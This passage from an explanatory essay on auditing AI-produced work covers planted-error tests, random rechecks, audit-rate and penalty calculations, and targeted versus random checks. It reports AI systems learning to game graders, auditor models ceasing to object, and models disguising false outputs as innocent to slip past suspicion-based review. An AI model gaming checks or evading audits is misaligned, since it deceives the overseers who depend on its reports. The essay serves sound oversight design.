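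Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical condition for when adding a checker helps. If every current checker receives the same evidence from a true log and a false one, no rule for combining their verdicts can separate the two logs. A new checker therefore helps only if it can distinguish some pair of cases that none of the others can. For the 1,000 runs, a program that reads the computing platform's own records may add more than a fourth language model that reads the AI's logs.

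### Pooling what the checkers find

The reviewer can also collect every error that any checker reports, without taking a vote. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

Pooling helped Shenoy and colleagues' auditors too. With partial identifications counted as half, one person found 22% of the planted flaws on average, two together found 34%, and all three to six people who audited a project found 47%. Three 30-minute reports by different people together scored 39% on the most important flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. But the people and AI models together never fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

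These pooled scores count a flaw as found if any report describes it, so they assume that somebody can tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. For the flawed projects, people's suggestions matched a planted flaw 64 times and failed to match one 195 times. The auditors' confidence was little help, with a median of 30% for the correct suggestions and 20% for the others. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked whether the ones that didn't match a planted error were valid. Pooling therefore misses fewer errors but leaves the reviewer with more claims to investigate.

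### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

Airports measure how often their baggage screeners miss weapons by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Many countries require this, and airports use the results to identify screeners who need to improve (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

A reviewer can test a checker in the same way. Someone copies 20 sound runs, falsifies the copies and mixes them with the runs the checker will examine. If the checker catches 16, the estimated miss rate is 20%, though with only 20 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Even if the checker catches all 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors with no misses.

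The test should also include untouched runs, since a checker that objects to everything would catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research (2026)* describes a test of this kind for scientific code written by AI. The checks stopped 64 of 65 planted defects, and the test included 69 changes with no planted defects for comparison. Most of the objections to those 69 were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so items presumed sound in such a test may also have flaws.

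Planted errors can also keep people alert. People searching for something rare miss it more often than they would if it were common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a T or an O among similar letters and added trials that always contained one of the two. The students became better at finding the letter that appeared in the added trials. When all the added trials contained a T, the students became no better at finding an O.

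The main weakness of planted errors is that they only measure how often the checker misses the kinds of error someone thought to plant. An AI can make other kinds. Suppose a checker catches nine kinds of error every time and never notices a tenth. A test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 10%, but if an AI uses only the tenth kind, the miss rate is 100%.

In Zhou's experiment, the main grader accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers before training and 91% after the model had learned what the grader tended to accept. Someone who measured the miss rate before training would have underestimated the rate after training, even though the grader and the type of question stayed the same.

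Planted errors may also look different from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues found visible artifacts in 24% of the planted images they studied. An AI checker that recognized planted errors could report all of them and still let the producer's own errors pass. The reviewer should keep the results secret from the producer, which could learn from a list of missed planted errors how to cheat without being caught.

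### Harder checks on part of the sample

A more direct way to find out what a checker misses is to recheck some of the work it has passed. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100 sampled logs and passes 95. A person then picks 20 of those 95 at random, checks them much more thoroughly, and finds that four are false. About a fifth of the 95 logs, or around 19, are therefore probably false. Unlike a test with planted errors, this estimate includes the falsehoods the producer actually chose.

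The harder check also restores some of the protection that a blind spot removes. In the earlier example, repeating 20 of the 100 sampled runs can expose invented ones. The reviewer needs to choose the 20 from all 100, including runs that look routine, because rechecking only those the first checker found suspicious would miss the ones it passed by mistake.

The second check must not be prone to the same mistakes as the first. A person who reads the AI reviewer's favorable report before checking the run may follow the same reasoning and overlook the same error. It is better to repeat the run without seeing the reported result or the first verdict. Shenoy and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a similar method for research audits, in which a weaker AI would try to replicate an experiment before seeing the original results.

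Even a thorough check can miss false claims. A formal proof checker comes closest to missing nothing, but it only works on claims that someone can state formally. For other work, the reviewer can say that 20 random checks using the best available method found nothing, and that the sample would probably have exposed any widespread falsehoods that the method can detect. The reviewer can't estimate how common other kinds of falsehood are.

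## Dividing a limited audit budget

In the last example, a harder check of 20 logs found four false ones. The reviewer can correct those four, but about 15 more of the 95 logs are probably false, and nobody knows which. A reviewer who doesn't have the budget to check the rest can either apply a remedy to the whole report, including the unchecked parts, or try to deter the AI from cheating.

Election audits rely only on correcting false results. A failed audit leads to a full hand count, which replaces the false result, so a hacker who doesn't fear prison is no more likely to succeed than one who does.

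### Substitutes for the full hand count

The closest substitute is to check every run in a report once the sample turns up a problem. This adds little work if problems are rare. If one report in 50 fails its first check and the reviewer then examines its other 900 runs, the average rises from 100 runs per report to 118. But if the checker often raises false alarms, the reviewer has to investigate its objections before deciding whether to expand the audit.

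Full review is practical only for some kinds of work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool can be worthwhile even if people review everything it produces, provided that checking the work takes much less effort than doing it, as when the AI copies specified facts out of documents. When checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision, full review cancels the benefit of using the AI.

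The reviewer could instead have a different model or a person redo the work, since a second copy of the same AI might cheat in the same way. Rejecting the report takes even less work. A company that rejects a report recommending method A can usually keep using method B, though election officials can't simply reject a result, because somebody has to take office.

A false run also casts doubt on all of the same AI's other work, so the remedy may have to cover more than one report. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose such a remedy for companies that use AI to develop AI. Auditors would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, without AI assistance, to check whether they understand it. If nobody does, the company would pause every release that depends on that work. After repeated failures,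 the team would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would withdraw the affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues want companies to commit to these consequences in advance. They calculate that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The scheme is still a proposal, so nobody knows how companies would behave if an audit result required them to withdraw a product.

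If the budget covers no such remedy, the reviewer can correct only the runs they check. If 30 false runs have turned a tie into a reported score of 530 to 470, a sample of 100 will probably include some of them, but only three on average. Correcting three gives 527 to 473, so method A still appears to win. The main benefit of the audit is then that the AI might have behaved better because it expected one.

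### When cheating stops paying

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a calculation in which offenders weigh the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. The same calculation shows how many audits a reviewer needs. Suppose an AI gains g if it cheats successfully and loses L if the reviewer catches it, both compared with doing honest work. The reviewer audits a share a of the items and catches a bad item with probability d when they audit it. On average, cheating earns:

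(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × L

This is zero or less when a × d is at least g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, the reviewer has to catch at least 10% of the cheating. A reviewer who notices only one bad item in five (d = 0.2) must then audit half of all items. If L is 3, the reviewer has to catch at least 25%, which this reviewer can't do because auditing every item would catch only 20%. The table gives the share of items to audit when g is 1.

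| Catch rate when auditing a bad item | Loss of 3 | Loss of 9 | Loss of 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | Impossible | 50% | 5% |

Doubling the catch rate deters cheating as much as doubling the number of audits. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends raising the catch rate with automated checks, which cost almost nothing to repeat.

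Checking more drafts less thoroughly can catch more errors, though. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewer on drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure per draft, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. One lookup in each of nine faulty drafts would therefore catch about three errors, while nine lookups in a single draft would catch one. The reviewer found the faulty line about twice as often as a random lookup would have, so the errors must have left clues. A careful cheat might remove those clues, and one lookup per draft would then catch only one or two of the nine errors.

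Reviewers can also reduce the gain from cheating by making honest work easier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by faking a statement of assets, which costs 0.2. If the lender catches the fake, the applicant ends up 2 units worse off than if the fake had succeeded. At a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes the statement. At 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at 20%. If the credential cost only 0.4, they would cost the same at 10%. Similarly, an AI has less to gain from cheating if the reviewer gives it enough computing time for all 1,000 runs and accepts a report that the experiment failed.

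In simple models, deterrence has a sharp threshold. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, describe people who claim benefits from an agency. In one example, half the people belong in a high category and half in a low one. Those in the low category receive 1 if they tell the truth and 2 if they claim to be in the high category, but lose 4 if the agency audits a false claim. They all lie if the agency audits fewer than 25% of high claims, and all tell the truth if it audits more. An audit rate just below the threshold also requires more audits than one just above it. At 24%, everyone makes a high claim, so the agency audits 24% of all the people and deters nobody. At 26%, only those who belong in the high category make a high claim, so the agency audits just 13% of all the people. Real populations are more varied, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that it can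 be best to deter most people and tolerate some cheating.

Das and colleagues also show that a fixed number of audits can fail when everyone cheats at once. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the top category pays $200 more than the next one, and a false claim to the top category costs $2,000 if the agency audits it. If all 1,000 claim to be in the top category and the agency can afford 100 audits, each faces a 10% chance of losing $2,000. The expected loss of $200 equals the gain, so nobody has a reason to stop lying. If only a few people lied, the agency could audit a larger share of the top claims, and liars would lose money on average. Copies of one AI may be especially prone to this problem because they tend to make the same decision.

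### Why larger penalties can mean fewer audits

According to the table, a reviewer can make up for a lack of audits with a large enough penalty. That works only if the reviewer keeps auditing after the cheating stops.

The inspection game, a standard model in economics and political science, shows what happens otherwise. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes an inspector who pays a cost k for each inspection and earns a reward r for each offense uncovered. Suppose k is 1 and r is 20. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of producers cheat. Suppose also that inspectors always notice cheating in the work they audit, and that g is 1 and L is 9. Cheating is then worthwhile only if inspectors audit less than 10% of the work. The game is in equilibrium when 5% of producers cheat and inspectors audit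 10% of the work, because neither side can do better by changing.

If the loss from being caught rises from 9 to 99, producers cheat less at first. Inspectors then catch too few cheaters to justify the cost of auditing, so they audit less, and cheating becomes attractive again. In the new equilibrium, inspectors audit 1% of the work, and 5% of producers still cheat. The political scientist George Tsebelis concluded in 1990 that penalties have no effect on crime.

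Ishikawa and Fontanari find that this paradox can disappear in small populations. In their simulations, inspectors and potential offenders copy peers who did better, until chance eliminates one kind of behavior. Cheating is more likely to die out when penalties are severe and, surprisingly, also when they are barely larger than the gain from cheating. But if inspectors are very scarce, as they would be if a few people oversaw thousands of AI agents, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

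AI auditors can lose their incentive to check in the same way. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a small coding model together. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined the task. The other, the auditor, wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail, or raised no objection. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved and the auditor had less and less to gain from testing. By the middle of training, the auditor raised no objection 99.7% of the time, and the remaining faulty programs got through.

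Agarwal and colleagues had more success with a controller that kept changing the rewards as the two models adapted. Faulty programs fell from 62% to 29% of all the solver's responses, but stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining tasks. When forced to attempt the tasks it had declined, the solver failed 86% of them. On a different set of problems, it produced fewer faulty programs than a model trained with simple fixed rewards, but also fewer correct ones. Each method had only one training run.

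A reviewer can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if an inspector with a limited number of inspections can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Das and colleagues prove that when the auditor commits first, a larger penalty can't make the auditor worse off. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit rate without weakening deterrence.

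It is easy to commit to the draw, since a program can select 100 runs from every report no matter how long ago the last false one turned up, but it is harder to commit to checking those runs carefully. When *Counting the Bandages* told its AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained errors, when 30% actually did, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so it missed more errors only because it checked less. A reviewer who has seen a long run of honest reports could also start checking less, so planted errors are useful even when the AI seems reliable.

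### Audits and fines in simulations

Cheating can persist even when honesty would earn more reward, if the AI learns in small steps. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) studies teams of simple AI agents that earn a shared reward for every task they complete. Any agent that witnesses an unsafe task can stop it by reporting it. An auditor picks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent.

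Suppose a task is worth 1, four agents witness it, and their expected fines for silence add up to 1.5. The team loses 0.5 overall if they all stay silent and nothing if they all report, so reporting is the better policy. But suppose all four follow the same policy, and training has already taught them silence. If each starts to report 1% of the time, they stop nearly 4% of the tasks and lose almost 0.04 in task value on average, while their expected fines fall by only 0.015. This reduces the reward, so training pushes them back to silence. Their expected fines would have to total more than 4 for a small increase in reporting to raise the reward.

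Casheekar and Tangirala's solution is to give groups of agents separate policies and audit one group heavily enough that it learns to report regardless of what the others do. The other groups then gain nothing by staying silent about the tasks it stops, so they need less auditing. In tests on 24 networks of witnesses, the share of unsafe tasks completed was 42 percentage points lower than under a plan with the same budget that ignored the order in which groups could learn. But fewer than 30 of 192 runs nearly eliminated unsafe tasks while completing at least 90% of the safe ones.

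A simulation with language models seems more encouraging. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* by Bańka and Chudziak (2026), one copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader and another played a risk manager. The trader proposed a deal and made four claims about it, such as whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30% of proposals. The rate of bad approvals was 0.6% when each audit checked one randomly chosen claim and 1.0% when it checked all four. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a random spot check was enough to discipline the trader.

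Their other results make deterrence an unlikely explanation. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the risk manager audited nothing. In one version, the trader gained 2 from a bad deal and lost 1 if an audit exposed it, so the risk manager would have needed to catch two-thirds of false proposals to make cheating unprofitable. It audited 30%, yet bad approvals were 0.4%. None of the single-claim audits failed, compared with 26% of the full audits, so they missed inconsistencies that full audits found. GPT-4.1 may have had little inclination to cheat in this game, and the result is little evidence of how a model inclined to cheat would behave.

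### Whether a penalty means anything to an AI

An AI has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. An operator might delete the copy that wrote a false report as soon as it delivers the work, whether or not anyone audits the work. If no penalty matters to the AI, L is zero, and by the formula, the reviewer must catch every instance of cheating.

Experiments somewhat support this doubt. When people play games in which players contribute to a common pool, letting them pay to punish one another usually keeps contributions up. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found the opposite among language models. Contributions fell most among the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change among the two that never punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment slightly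 reduced contributions. In both studies, the models punished one another within a game, which is quite different from an operator penalizing a false report.

A penalty in training doesn't require the AI to care about anything. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that a reward signal makes some behavior more likely, whether or not the model thinks about rewards. If a developer penalizes an AI in training whenever an audit exposes a false run, the AI should produce fewer false runs of the kinds that audits expose, but it may also learn to produce the kinds that audits miss.

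Some models respond to penalties and rewards described in their instructions. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language models overstated their confidence when this helped them win tasks. They overstated it much less under scoring rules designed to reward honesty, including one backed by audits, but only after receiving help to calculate what each answer would earn them. A threatened penalty may therefore fail to deter a model that would respond to it if it understood the consequences.

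The operator can also choose penalties that are useful even if the AI doesn't care about them. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a system that promotes or demotes AI agents after reviewing their work, and enforces their budgets and permissions in software. An agent that loses access to the company's servers when it is demoted can do less damage.

It is easier to see how penalties would work on the company that supplies the AI, because companies care about money. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a provider that might secretly substitute a cheaper model. The customer pays according to quality and can pay extra for a closer inspection. In theory, the customer could promise an enormous payment for passing an inspection and then inspect almost never, cutting inspection costs to nearly zero. Saig and colleagues consider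 this unrealistic and rule it out, for instance by limiting what the customer can promise. A contract that pays for quality can deter a provider from cheating its customers, but it can't directly deter a model that deceives the provider too. It does give the provider a reason to look for such deception.

Deterrence is too uncertain for a reviewer to rely on when the work is important. Rejecting a report or repeating the experiment works whatever the AI's motives are.

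### Checking suspicious items or random ones

A reviewer can often tell which items are more likely to be false. Checking mostly those items catches more ordinary mistakes, but an AI that knows what looks suspicious can make its false work look normal.

Suppose the reviewer has 100 outputs and can check ten, and a program ranks the outputs by how suspicious they look. The reviewer could draw all ten at random, check the ten most suspicious, or check the five most suspicious and draw five of the other 95 at random. The table gives the chance of checking at least one false output. "Suspicious" means the false output ranks in the top five, and "innocent" means it ranks below the top ten.

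| How the reviewer divides ten checks | One false output, suspicious | One false output, innocent | Ten false outputs, all innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All random | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| Half and half | 100% | 5% | 43% |
| All targeted | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Complete targeting fails against an AI that can make its false outputs look innocent, however many it produces. The AI can also make a few honest outputs look suspicious to use up the checks. Random draws give the best protection against such an AI, but they waste most of the checks if false outputs usually look suspicious. If there is only one false output, the half-and-half plan does better than random draws when that output has more than a 5% chance of looking suspicious. The same choice arises in AI control protocols, which aim to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, when a small amount of trusted review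 has to be divided among many actions.

Choosing half the checks at random also preserves some deterrence. If the AI can make its false outputs look innocent and the checks are perfect, each false output has a 1 in 19 chance of being caught, so a penalty of 18 times the gain makes cheating unprofitable. With ten random checks, nine times the gain would be enough. If every check were targeted, no penalty would deter the AI, because its false outputs would never be checked.

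Targeting items by what the AI could gain from falsifying them is safer, because the AI can't change that gain by altering how the items look. Suppose the penalty is 19 and checks are perfect. For 80 routine outputs, cheating gains 1, so a 5% audit rate is enough. For the 20 that decide the report's conclusion, cheating gains 6, so the rate has to be 24%. The reviewer needs four checks for the routine outputs and an average of 4.8 for the important ones, which fits within the budget of ten. If the reviewer spread ten checks evenly, the important outputs would be audited at only 10%, and the AI would still expect to gain by cheating on them. Das and colleagues' best policies follow a similar principle, setting audit rates so that no false claim is much more attractive than the others. Kim (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, recommends planning AI oversight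 as this kind of game, in which a defender allocates scarce resources to counter an attacker who adapts.

Even when the AI isn't cheating, targeting by suspicion may help less than expected. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compared ways of choosing which AI judgments people should check to estimate an average. The best practical method needed about 10% fewer checks than random selection. Choosing the items AI judges were least certain about did about as well as random selection, and choosing the items they disagreed on did clearly worse.

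*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a formula for combining both approaches. The formula sets each group's audit rate in proportion to how much results vary within the group, but never below a minimum. If half the cases are bad in one group and 1% in another, the first group's audit rate is about five times the second's, unless the minimum raises the second's rate. In a simulation, random auditing gave estimates with about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation.

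The minimum rate also lets the reviewer estimate how much false work the suspicion ranking misses, just as rechecking a random sample of the approved logs shows what an AI reviewer misses. The five random checks in the half-and-half plan would give only a very rough estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest a version for AI auditors in which a more reliable judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of those it passes. The system makes the random choice only after the solver has answered and the auditor has given its verdict, and hides it from both. An auditor that is lazy or colluding with the solver therefore can't protect a false answer from review by passing it.

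People can undermine the random share too, by skipping items that seem unlikely to be worth the effort. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, auditors may drop an audit if a preliminary look suggests that the risk is low, unless they chose that audit to meet a random quota.
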